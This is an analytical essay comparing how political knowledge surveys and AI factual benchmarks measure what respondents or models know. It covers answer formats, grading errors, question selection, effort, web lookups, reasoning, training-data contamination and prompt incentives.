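Sometimes a model does better with options because it has the fact but can't produce it unaided. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for such facts using 2,150 statements from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the preceding text in the article. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a direct question is "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" and the reverse is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

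Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them unless they reasoned first. Calderon and colleagues conclude that most remaining errors come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

Their definitions widen the gap between what a model appears to encode and what it appears to know. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of success on each task and question would appear to encode 99 per cent of facts but know only 66 per cent. Real results on the same fact won't be independent, so this example overstates the effect, but the definitions probably account for some of the gap.

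The reverse questions provide better evidence because they can be compared with similar direct questions. Without answer options, GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. With options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Unless the reverse questions had wrong options that were easier to rule out, the models had learned the connection but couldn't always recall it in both directions.

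Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, deliberately produced the same kind of gap by pruning a model, which means deleting some of its internal numbers so that it takes less computation to run. They then retested it on questions it had answered correctly in both formats before pruning. The pruned model could still choose the right option but could no longer give the answer without seeing the options on 12 per cent of these questions in English, 39 per cent in Swahili and 50 per cent in Bengali. Making the distractors more similar to the right answer barely changed the overall rate.

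Wen and colleagues also tested whether options help only by showing what kind of answer to give. Accuracy was 47 per cent with no options, 42 per cent with only the distractors and 76 per cent when the list included the right answer. When they sampled ten answers from the pruned model on questions it had failed, the right answer turned up about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the original model on the questions it had failed. The pruned model seems to have ranked many right answers just below the ones it gave, which fits the definition of partial knowledge better than that of ignorance.

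### Applying the rules of educational testing

Teachers and examiners have long had rules for writing fair multiple-choice questions. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, applied 19 of them to 12 AI benchmarks, using language models as judges. The rules require, for example, that a question be clear on its own, that every wrong option be plausible, and that only one option be correct. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, as more than 90 per cent of the questions in seven of the benchmarks probably do. Every question they checked from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke at least two, while benchmarks taken from student exams did much better.

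The counts are rough estimates because the judges are imperfect. The best single judge matched human annotators on 82 per cent of the labels for writing errors, but a judge that never found an error would have matched them on 74 per cent.

BenchMarker also checks for shortcuts, which it counts only when a model can answer from the options without working out what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models could answer 83 per cent of the questions from the options alone, but only 6 per cent counted as shortcuts. The lower figure may be too low, because the audit also found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions online, and a model that had memorised a question could easily work it out from the options.

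Badly written questions seem to lower models' scores. Ten models averaged 75 per cent on questions that broke two or more question-writing rules and 83 per cent on the others. Harder subjects may also have clumsier questions, so the broken rules might not explain the whole difference. Removing the flawed questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. Removing the shortcuts did not change any rankings.

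Adding distractors to make a test harder can also introduce extra correct options. MMLU-Pro added distractors to MMLU, and average accuracy was 16 points lower than on the original. But the share of questions where BenchMarker detected more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 per cent. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the keyed answer is "zero". One of the new distractors is "does not change", so a model that chooses it is marked wrong for a correct answer.

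### What a drop without options shows

Closed-ended questions still have some advantages. Anyone can grade them the same way without a second model, and a model can't get credit for a vague reply or a list of several answers. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free answers for this reason. A model's choice among the distractors also carries information about its ability, as Fei and colleagues found. Cost is a weaker argument than it used to be, because models write longer replies when they have options to consider, and this can cost more than paying a second model to grade free answers.

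Many multiple-choice questions also don't work without their options. "Which of the following is true?" is an obvious example, but Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they reviewed because the questions weren't specific enough or had several right answers. If a tester removes the options without checking for these problems, some of the drop in accuracy will come from reasonable answers that don't match the reference.

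When a model's score drops without answer options, we can conclude that it can't reliably produce those answers in that format. This matters to users, who rarely supply four options with their questions. We can't conclude that the model is ignorant of the facts it failed to produce, or that it knew everything it got right with options. To check whether it knows more than it produced, a tester can take the questions it failed without options, make sure they are clear, and ask them again with difficult distractors, varying the order of the options. If the model does clearly better than chance, it must be recognising some of the answers or at least ruling out some of the distractors, so it knows more than its free answers suggested.

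## Which facts are asked and what counts as correct

Somebody has to decide which facts to ask about and, when a test has no answer options, which replies are correct. Both decisions can change a score a lot while the respondents' knowledge stays the same.

### How the ANES graded answers about William Rehnquist

When William Rehnquist was chief justice, the ANES gave people his name and asked, "What job or political office does he NOW hold?" Coders coded each transcribed answer as "correct" or "incorrect". From the 1980s to 2004, the public data included only these codes, so researchers couldn't see what people had said. According to Boudreau and Lupia, almost nobody questioned whether the codes were valid.

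Gibson and Caldeira read the transcripts and found that the answers coders had marked incorrect often showed at least partial knowledge. To count as correct, an answer had to include both "Chief Justice" and "Supreme Court", so someone who said that Rehnquist was on the Supreme Court scored zero, the same as someone who thought he was a senator.

The required answer, "Chief Justice of the U.S. Supreme Court", was also technically wrong, as Gibson points out in an abstract for ANES's *Conference on Optimal Coding of Open-Ended Survey Data*. Rehnquist's official title was Chief Justice of the United States, and a coder who applied the rule literally would have marked that title incorrect.

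Gibson and Caldeira also asked about Rehnquist in their own telephone survey. In the open-ended version, 12 per cent said he was chief justice and another 30 per cent said he was a Supreme Court justice, so the score could be 12 or 42 per cent, depending on how strict the grader was. Among people who chose from three names, 71 per cent answered correctly. Strict grading therefore accounts for about half of the 59-point gap between the two formats.

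The 12 per cent figure is a reasonable estimate of how many people could name Rehnquist's office exactly. The mistake was to treat the other 88 per cent as knowing nothing about him.

### What the ANES changed

ANES's *2008 Open Ended Coding Project* acknowledges that the instructions for coding answers in earlier surveys were often vague, undocumented or both. Usually only one person coded the answers, and nobody reported how reliable the codes were. For the 2008 survey, ANES wrote specific rules and had at least two coders apply them independently before settling their disagreements. It also published the rules, the rate of agreement and the answers themselves.

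The answers show how hard the coders' job is. The blog post *Coding Responses* (2009) lists replies about Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. "Specker of the house" is obviously right despite the spelling. "Congresswoman in Ca. 8th district" is true but leaves out the office the question was about. "Majority leader in congress, democrat" gives the wrong office, but whoever said it knew roughly who she was.

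DeBell (2013), in *Harder Than It Looks*, recommended recognising partly correct answers, which lets a survey report them separately, as the ANES did for the question about John Roberts in 2012. DeBell also found that a computer program assigned nearly the same codes as a team of people, at much lower cost.

### Errors in the answer key

AI tests have similar problems. To check SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of its questions, then looked at why the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong.

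| Reason for the "incorrect" grade | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| The grader misjudged the answer | 15 |
| The person gave an incomplete answer or misread a source | 13 |
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |

Fewer than a quarter of these errors were the person's own. Some of the faulty questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. For others, reputable sources disagreed, for instance about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

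Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. This hardly matters for a model that gets 40 per cent right, because nearly all of its errors are real. But for a model that gets 95 per cent right, the faulty questions could account for more than half of its errors.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google created SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that Epoch AI uses. They tracked how Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score changed as they edited the test. The F-score combines accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F-score is almost the same as its accuracy.

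| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Removed repetitive and other unsuitable questions, balanced topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepted a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Removed questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

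Accepting a range of numbers raised the score on the same questions by 1.9 points. Under the old rules, a reply that P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India for one year and 162 days counted as wrong because the reference answer was one year and 161 days. Another reply counted as wrong because its figure for visitors to Edinburgh Castle was off by 46 out of 2.1 million. The new answer key allows a margin of about 1 per cent for medium-sized numbers and 5 per cent for very large ones, but small counts must still be exact.

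### When graders disagree

Even with a correct answer key, graders can disagree about a reply. Haas and colleagues had the same AI grader mark each reply ten times, with a setting that made its output more random, and then read the replies whose grades varied most. Many of these added information, gave an approximate number or claimed that the answer wasn't available. Haas and colleagues revised the instructions so that the grader judges only the part of a reply that answers the question. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

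Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared three graders in an experiment on whether models follow stated scoring rules. Two were AI models, and the third was a program that looked for accepted versions of the answer and standard abstention phrases. Moon labelled the replies without seeing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. Anthropic's Claude served as a second rater, so the final labels aren't purely human.

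| Grader | Agreement with the labels on 240 random replies |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 97.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% |
| String matching | 83.8% |

Moon also labelled 60 replies on which Qwen and the string-matching program disagreed. Qwen agreed with Moon's label on 86.7 per cent of them, and the program agreed on 10 per cent. Replacing Qwen with the program changed two of Moon's main conclusions, including the one about whether models' decisions to answer were consistent with their stated confidence.

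An AI grader with an error rate of about 3 per cent is good enough to compare models whose scores are ten points apart. String matching is riskier because its error rate is about 16 per cent, and its errors may affect some models more than others. For example, if it misses correct answers in long replies, models that write long replies will get scores that are too low.

### Answers that used to be right

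Some wrong answers were right when the respondent learned them. Rehnquist died in September 2005, so a person who called him chief justice in 2006 had outdated knowledge. A language model whose training data ended in August 2005 would also name Rehnquist, and could name his successor, John Roberts, only by looking up the answer.

The standard battery of political knowledge questions has the same weakness. The Democrats controlled the House of Representatives for four decades before January 1995. Anyone who had learned at school that the Democrats controlled the House and never checked again would have been right in Delli Carpini and Keeter's data from 1990 and 1991, and wrong a few years later.

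Whether people know recent political facts depends partly on how much news coverage those facts receive. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014), in *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge*, analysed 335 questions from 31 national telephone surveys conducted between 2007 and 2010. They treated a fact as recent if it was established in the 100 days before the survey. For recent facts about political figures and institutions, an increase from no news stories to about 8,000 in the previous six weeks raised the chance of a correct answer by 55 percentage points. This estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 20 to 77 points, because it comes from only 30 questions. Coverage had no clear effect on knowledge of older facts of the same kind.

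Test designers can avoid outdated answers by choosing facts that don't change. This is why a SimpleQA question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify the season. Wei and colleagues also required every answer to be available by the end of 2023. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the newer FACTS Parametric test also uses only facts that are permanent or tied to a date, such as who was president in 1995.

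This makes the tests fairer to models whose training data ended at different times. But a high score then doesn't show whether a model will give outdated answers about current officeholders. To find out, a tester could ask who holds an office now and who held it before the model's training data ended. A model that gets only the second question right has outdated knowledge, while one that gets both wrong may never have known the answer.

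### Does anyone need to know these facts?

The political scientist Arthur Lupia objects that researchers choose quiz facts subjectively, without showing that voters need them. If voters don't need to know what majority is needed to override a veto, a low score on that question is no reason to worry about democracy.

Defenders of these quizzes reply that the particular facts don't matter much because the same people tend to do well on different questions. They treat a quiz as a sample of what someone knows. In Delli Carpini and Keeter's discussion groups, people's scores on a four-question test predicted how many facts they used in conversation, which supports this view. Other researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a common cause behind correlated answers, and they interpret that cause as general political knowledge.

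Boudreau and Lupia reply that factor analysis is meaningful only if the questions come from a credible theory of what information people need. Answers to 20 questions about baseball would be highly correlated, because fans would do well on all of them, but the correlation wouldn't show that anyone needs to know about baseball.

The defence works for predicting who knows other facts of a similar kind, but it is less convincing for measuring the knowledge voters need to make decisions. Barabas and colleagues cite Martin Gilens's argument that many people with full general knowledge of politics still lack policy-specific facts that would change their opinions.

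Lupia's objection also applies to AI tests, because few people seem to need facts such as when a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. FACTS Parametric started with questions that many users had shown interest in, which is at least evidence that people want the answers. But it then kept only the questions that were difficult for models, so a score of 50 per cent doesn't mean that a model fails half of the questions users ask.

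### General facts and policy facts

The choice of facts can also change which groups seem to know more. Barabas and colleagues classified their questions by whether the fact was recent and whether it was about a specific policy. They then estimated how much more likely college graduates were to answer correctly than people with only a high school diploma.

| Type of fact | Example | Questions | Graduates' advantage |
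| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, long-standing | Who is the prime minister of Great Britain? | 107 | 27 points |
| General, recent | To what cabinet post has Obama nominated Hillary Clinton? | 30 | 25 points |
| Policy, long-standing | Are children born in the U.S. to illegal immigrants automatically citizens? | 85 | 12 points |
| Policy, recent | Does Bush plan to increase the number of troops in Iraq? | 113 | 7 points |

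Delli Carpini and Keeter's five questions are about parties, institutions and officeholders, and their answers rarely change, so the questions belong in the first row, where education makes the most difference. A researcher who asked only about recent policy would find a gap between graduates and others about a quarter as large.

Part of this difference may come from the format of the questions. Barabas and colleagues' examples of policy questions have only two or three options, and when people who don't know the answer guess blindly between two options, the gap in scores is half the gap in knowledge. Barabas and colleagues account for the number of options when estimating how hard a question is, but not when estimating the effect of education. Some of the difference is probably real, though, because schools teach more about institutions than about current policy.

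Question choice also affects the gender gap. Barabas and colleagues cite earlier research in which the gap disappeared or reversed on topics especially relevant to women, such as the number of women on the Supreme Court. They conclude that women are more inclined to learn about such topics than researchers had realised. Some of the gap that remains after accounting for willingness to answer may therefore reflect which facts researchers choose to ask about.

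### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Low scores on SimpleQA partly result from how its designers chose the questions. They screened out easy questions using four model responses, which for most of the process all came from versions of GPT-4. Later, they replaced one of the four with a response from the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the test slightly easier. Such screening makes a test more useful for comparing strong models, but it also means the designers largely determine how high the scores are.

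Selecting questions that particular models get wrong can also affect the rankings. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. The table compares F-scores on the original and cleaned-up tests, using the same AI grader for both.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
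| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead of o4-mini on the original test but behind it on the new one. This may be because the three models used to choose the new test's questions included Claude Sonnet 4's predecessor, along with GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4 may fail many of the same questions as its predecessor. The new test also has a different mix of topics and answer types, which could have favoured o4-mini.

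### Popular and obscure subjects

Models know more about popular subjects than obscure ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects whose popularity is measured by their Wikipedia page views. Accuracy rose with popularity for nearly every type of question, such as who directed a film. Larger models did better on popular subjects, but hardly any better on obscure ones.

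Models have since improved on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38 per cent right in 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro got 71 per cent in early 2026. But a model's score still depends on how obscure the questions are, as this invented example shows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular subjects | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Obscure subjects | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Test with 80% popular subjects | 76% | 70% | 66% |
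| Test with half of each | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| Test with 20% popular subjects | 34% | 40% | 24% |

Model A's score can be anywhere from 20 to 90 per cent depending on the mix of questions, and there is no natural list of all facts by which to choose the right mix. It therefore makes no sense to say that the model "knows 50 per cent of facts". The same is true of the public, whose score depends on whether researchers ask about the vice president or the veto.

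Comparing models on the same questions is more informative. Model A beats Model C on every mix, so we can say that A knows more about these kinds of subjects. But whether A beats B depends on the mix. Political scientists face this problem when they combine different kinds of questions into one score. According to *An Analysis of ANES Items and Their Use*, they typically assume that questions about officeholders and party positions form a single scale on which groups can be compared. Barabas and colleagues found that the gap between two groups can be much larger on one kind of fact than on another, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

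A tester can deal with this by reporting separate scores for different kinds of facts. Moon's sample allows this for popularity because it includes 50 PopQA questions from each tenth of the popularity range. If one model leads in every tenth, its lead doesn't depend on how many popular subjects the tester included.

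## Effort, time and looking up the answer

People can fail to give a fact they know because a question comes without warning and they have little reason to try. An ordinary survey counts them as ignorant. People taking an online survey can also find a fact they don't know by searching the web for half a minute, and the survey may then count them as knowledgeable.

### A dollar, a day or both

In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, Prior and Lupia (2008) tested the effects of effort and time in an online survey of 1,220 Americans shortly before the 2004 presidential election. Everyone got 14 questions, such as how long a senator's term lasts and what share of Americans had no health insurance. The survey encouraged guessing and offered no "don't know" option, so any gains from effort or time were in addition to those from extra guessing.

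A random half of the respondents earned a dollar for each correct answer. Separately, a random half had 24 hours to answer all the questions, while the others had one minute per question. The last column comes from an earlier version of the paper, *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them* (2006).

| Condition | Average correct out of 14 | Change | Fewer than three correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
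| One minute, no pay | 4.5 | | 28% |
| One minute, $1 per correct answer | 5.0 | +11% | 21% |
| 24 hours, no pay | 5.4 | +18% | 18% |
| 24 hours, $1 per correct answer | 5.6 | +24% | 15% |

(The changes come from unrounded averages.)

The percentages make the effects look bigger than they are, since half a question out of 14 is less than four percentage points. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect of the payment could be from almost nothing to nearly a whole question. Even with a day and a dollar per answer, people got only 40 per cent right, so haste and indifference explain a small part of the control group's failures, though a bigger reward might have done more.

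Memory may not explain all of the gain from payment either. Some questions were politically charged, such as what the 9/11 Commission concluded about Iraq and al-Qaeda, and payment can also make people's answers less partisan.

### Who gained

| Group | One minute, no pay | One minute, $1 | 24 hours, $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow politics most of the time | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Follow politics some of the time | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
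| Follow politics less than that | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Men | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Women | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| White | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Nonwhite | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Under 35 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 60 and over | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

Payment helped moderately interested people most, raising their scores by about a third. The least interested did not improve, presumably because they knew too little for extra effort to help.

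The gaps between men and women and between white and nonwhite respondents were also wider when respondents were paid, which counts against the idea that women or nonwhite people score lower because they try less hard in surveys. The evidence of widening is stronger for the racial gap than for the gender gap, where it could easily be chance. After adjusting for education, interest and other characteristics, women trailed men by 0.4 of a question without payment and 0.9 with it, but the standard error of that increase is nearly 0.4.

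Extra time helped different people, most of all those aged 60 and over. The least interested people answered more than one additional question correctly when they had both extra time and pay. After the same adjustments, the most interested people led the least interested by 2.3 questions when they had a minute and a dollar, but by only 1.1 when they had a day and a dollar.

Prior and Lupia conclude that one time limit measures quick recall of facts stored in memory, while the other measures what they call political learning skills, the ability to find an answer when given the chance. They give the example of a professor who can't say what share of the Kansas vote John Kerry won in 2004 but knows exactly where to look. Voters can also look things up before an election, so poor recall doesn't prove that they vote in ignorance, though Prior and Lupia acknowledge that voters may not use the opportunity.

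Prior and Lupia wanted the people who had 24 hours to be able to look up the answers. One could object to calling the result knowledge, because under Luskin and Sood's definition, an answer that someone finds only after hearing the question doesn't count. We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from searching and how much from thinking for longer, because no group had a day without access to sources.

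The objection is harder to dismiss for the respondents who were offered a dollar and had one minute to answer. Most lookups in a later online survey took under 40 seconds, so some of the paid respondents may have searched the web. They spent longer on the questions, which could mean that they looked up answers or that they tried harder to remember them. I think effort is the better explanation because some respondents used WebTV, which put the internet on a television and would have made quick searches clumsy, and because payment didn't help people under 35, who looked up answers more often than older people in later research.

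### Catching people who look up answers

The American National Election Studies (ANES) ran its 2016 survey both face to face and online. In person, 23 per cent of respondents correctly said that senators serve six years, compared with 45 per cent online. Different kinds of people may have agreed to take part in each version, but some of the gap is probably due to online respondents looking up the answer.

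Researchers detect lookups with catch questions, which are so obscure that anyone who answers correctly almost certainly looked up the answer. One asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Geer v. Connecticut*. Between 2019 and 2020, five studies with nearly 15,000 American respondents used such questions to compare ways of preventing lookups.

| Method | Looked up without it | Looked up with it |
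| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction not to look up answers (six tests) | 17–29% | 6–11% |
| Asking people who were caught to stop (two tests) | 19–24% | 9–13% |
| Instruction, a promise and a request to stop if caught | 24% | 3% |
| Showing an official's photo instead of a name (three tests) | 3–10% | 0–2% |

The instruction cut lookups by about two-thirds. In three of the studies it was unusually blunt, warning people that a correct answer to some questions would show they had probably looked it up. At least 95 per cent of people promised not to search, but adding either the promise or the request to stop alone to the instruction had no consistent effect. Using the instruction, the promise and the request together brought lookups down to 3 per cent.

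Asking people whether they looked anything up works less well. In one of the studies, 75 per cent of those who answered a catch question correctly admitted to searching, but among those told not to search, only 56 per cent admitted it. Telling people not to search reduces lookups but makes the remaining ones harder to detect by asking.

Catch questions miss people who search for the answer and fail to find it. They can also overstate how often people look up answers to easier questions, because people mostly look up what they don't know.

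### What lookups do to a score

If lookups raised everyone's score equally, researchers could still use the scores to rank people. Another team tested whether they do with about 2,000 students, telling a random half not to look up answers and the other half that it was fine. The last two rows show how many standard deviations a student's score rose for each additional standard deviation of political interest, or of effort on the rest of the survey.

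| | Told not to look up | Told it was fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked up answers | 20–22% | 69–72% |
| Average on a six-question test | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average on a ten-question test | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Link with political interest | 0.28–0.29 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Link with survey effort | 0.02–0.03 | 0.27–0.36 |

When people were allowed to look up answers, their political knowledge scores partly measured diligence. The scores also seemed to predict political participation less well, though that difference could be due to chance. In a separate national sample, 11 per cent of people looked up the answer to a catch question after being told not to. Their knowledge scores had no clear link with their interest in politics.

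The students' results also bear on Prior and Lupia's claim that ordinary surveys measure effort along with knowledge. When the researchers discouraged lookups, students who tried harder scored barely higher. But the researchers measured effort by whether students read the instructions and paid attention, which students can do without trying hard to remember the answers.

### Why reasoning helps a model recall one fact

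Developers can give a language model something like extra time by letting it reason, which means writing intermediate text before its final answer. This clearly helps with a maths problem, where one step leads to the next. It is less obvious why it should help with a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", which has no steps to work through.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, so the stored knowledge stayed the same. The tests were SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. The table shows accuracy for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

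| Condition | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler in place of reasoning | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning whose stated facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The filler was the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. It helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), so more text allows more computation before the answer. Some of the gain might come from switching to reasoning mode, which training may have favoured. But the full-length filler did better than a single "Let me think.", so the extra computation also helped. On SimpleQA Verified, adding more filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens.

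The content of the reasoning also helps. The model named the wrong king of Nepal without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, it listed the earlier kings and then correctly answered Birendra. To test whether such facts help in general, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length.

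Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to these related facts. That may be true when a model gets up to 100 attempts at each question, which is how they mainly measured the benefit. With a single attempt, the filler alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain.

Recalling related facts can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA Verified, answers were right 41 per cent of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct and 26 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

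Calderon and colleagues provide evidence that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 20 per cent of those it showed no sign of having encoded. The models also gave the right answer more consistently across repeated attempts when they reasoned, which wouldn't happen if reasoning only made their guesses more varied.

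The strongest models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts without reasoning, and 11 or 12 per cent with it. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11 points on facts from popular pages. Gekhman and colleagues found smaller relative benefits in more capable models, so today's best models may gain less.

Asking a model to try harder adds much less if it already reasons. Telling OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to "think step-by-step" raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by only about one point, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

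### Web search and test questions in training data

Calderon and colleagues define factual knowledge as answering short questions correctly "without external tools". A model with web search is much like Prior and Lupia's respondents who had 24 hours to answer. Its score depends on whether the answer is online and whether the model searches for the right thing and understands what it finds.

Search can't always make up for missing knowledge. On the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond, people with PhDs in the relevant field get 65 per cent right. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access get 34 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Answers to SimpleQA questions, such as the name of an obscure award winner, are much easier to look up, so search should make a bigger difference there.

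Testers can prevent lookups by disconnecting a model from the web, which is more reliable than asking survey respondents to promise not to look up answers. Gekhman and colleagues did this, although the models' reasoning still often included plans to search. If a tester can't tell whether a commercial service is searching, a catch question could help too, by asking about something unpredictable that happened after the model's training data ended.

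A model's training data may also include the test questions and answers. This differs from looking them up, because the model has the answer before the tester asks. It may know those facts, but its score on them no longer indicates how many other facts it knows. Suppose a model knows half of all facts of a certain kind, and it learned the answers to a tenth of the test's questions because they were in its training data. It would score about 55 per cent (10 plus half of 90), which overestimates its wider knowledge by five points.

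The best way to check whether publishing questions has inflated a model's score is to compare its score on published questions with its score on equally difficult private ones. On AA-Omniscience, the average scores on the two sets were nearly the same, so publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have inflated scores much overall, though it could have inflated a few models' scores more.

### Promising a model a tip

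Some users promise a model money or threaten it, hoping for a better answer. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such prompts on five models, using GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The prompts included a $1,000 tip, a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. Each model answered each question 25 times under every condition.

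The prompts had no meaningful overall effect. Each test had 40 comparisons with the ordinary prompt, of which 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two on each test, but the significant effects went in both directions. A story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points, while an email threatening to shut the model down lowered the scores of both Gemini models, which sometimes discussed the email instead of answering.

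Meincke and colleagues also report that accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points and fell by as much as 35. Many of these changes could be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores in two sets of 25 attempts will typically differ by about 14 points. Among thousands of comparisons, a few much larger differences are inevitable.

Other experiments also found small effects. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offering money to a small model, Mistral 7B, raised its rating of its own motivation from 81 to 85 but lowered its performance by about 2 per cent and made its replies slightly shorter. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) found that adding emotions such as anger and encouragement to prompts changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.2 per cent. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*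 (2026) found mostly small average shifts.

Prior and Lupia found that paying people a dollar raised their scores by nearly four percentage points, while Meincke and colleagues found that promised tips had no reliable effect on models. The comparison is rough, because the tips study used hard science and engineering questions and models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody has run quite the same experiment as Prior and Lupia's on a model. Payment presumably works by making people think for longer, and a tester can make a model think for longer directly by changing its reasoning setting. Unlike tips, prompts that state how many points a wrong answer loses give the model a reason to abstain.

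### Knowledge, effort or access

Paying survey respondents under a one-minute limit and letting a model reason without web search mainly change how much effort goes into answering. When either raises a score, the gain reflects knowledge that the lower score missed, except for answers that people looked up or that the model worked out from other facts. The lower score is then partly an artifact of how the answers were obtained.

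Lookups and web search change access to sources, so the extra correct answers don't show what the person or model knew beforehand. Prior and Lupia's 24-hour condition changed both effort and access, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from each. Only exposure to test questions in training changes knowledge itself, and it may add little beyond the facts on the test.

To compare what two models know, a tester should therefore turn search off, let both models reason, and use questions that neither has seen. Someone choosing a model for everyday work should test it with search on, because finding the right answer is part of that work.

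## Rewards and penalties for answering

Prior and Lupia paid people for correct answers, which gave them a reason to guess even when they had no idea. Other political scientists have also paid for "don't know" (DK) responses, to find out how many people will admit that they don't know. AI researchers now similarly tell a language model how many points it will earn for a correct answer, an error or an abstention.

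### The pleasure of favouring one's party

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as how much unemployment rose under George W. Bush. Many researchers have concluded that the two parties' supporters believe different things. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, suggest that some people doubt the answer they give but enjoy making their own side look good, which the researchers call cheerleading. In their model, a person chooses the reply with the highest value:

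value of a reply = h + I × p + c × e

Here p is the probability the person gives to the reply being correct, and I is the payment for a correct answer. c is the pleasure of favouring one's party, and e is 1 if the reply favours the party and 0 if it doesn't. The first term, h, is the value of being honest. Bullock and colleagues set h equal to p, so people get more satisfaction from a reply the more they believe it. A "don't know" (DK) reply has a fixed value, made up of a small reward for honesty and any payment for choosing it.

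The table applies the model to three invented Democrats who must choose between an answer that favours Democrats and one that favours Republicans. A correct answer pays 1, and a DK is worth 1.25 when it earns a payment.

| The person's view | p for the Democratic answer | c | No payment | Payment for correct answers | Payment for correct answers and DKs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Republican answer is probably right | 0.2 | 0.8 | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
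| No idea | 0.5 | 0.2 | Democratic | Democratic | DK |
| The Democratic answer is probably right | 0.8 | 0.2 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |

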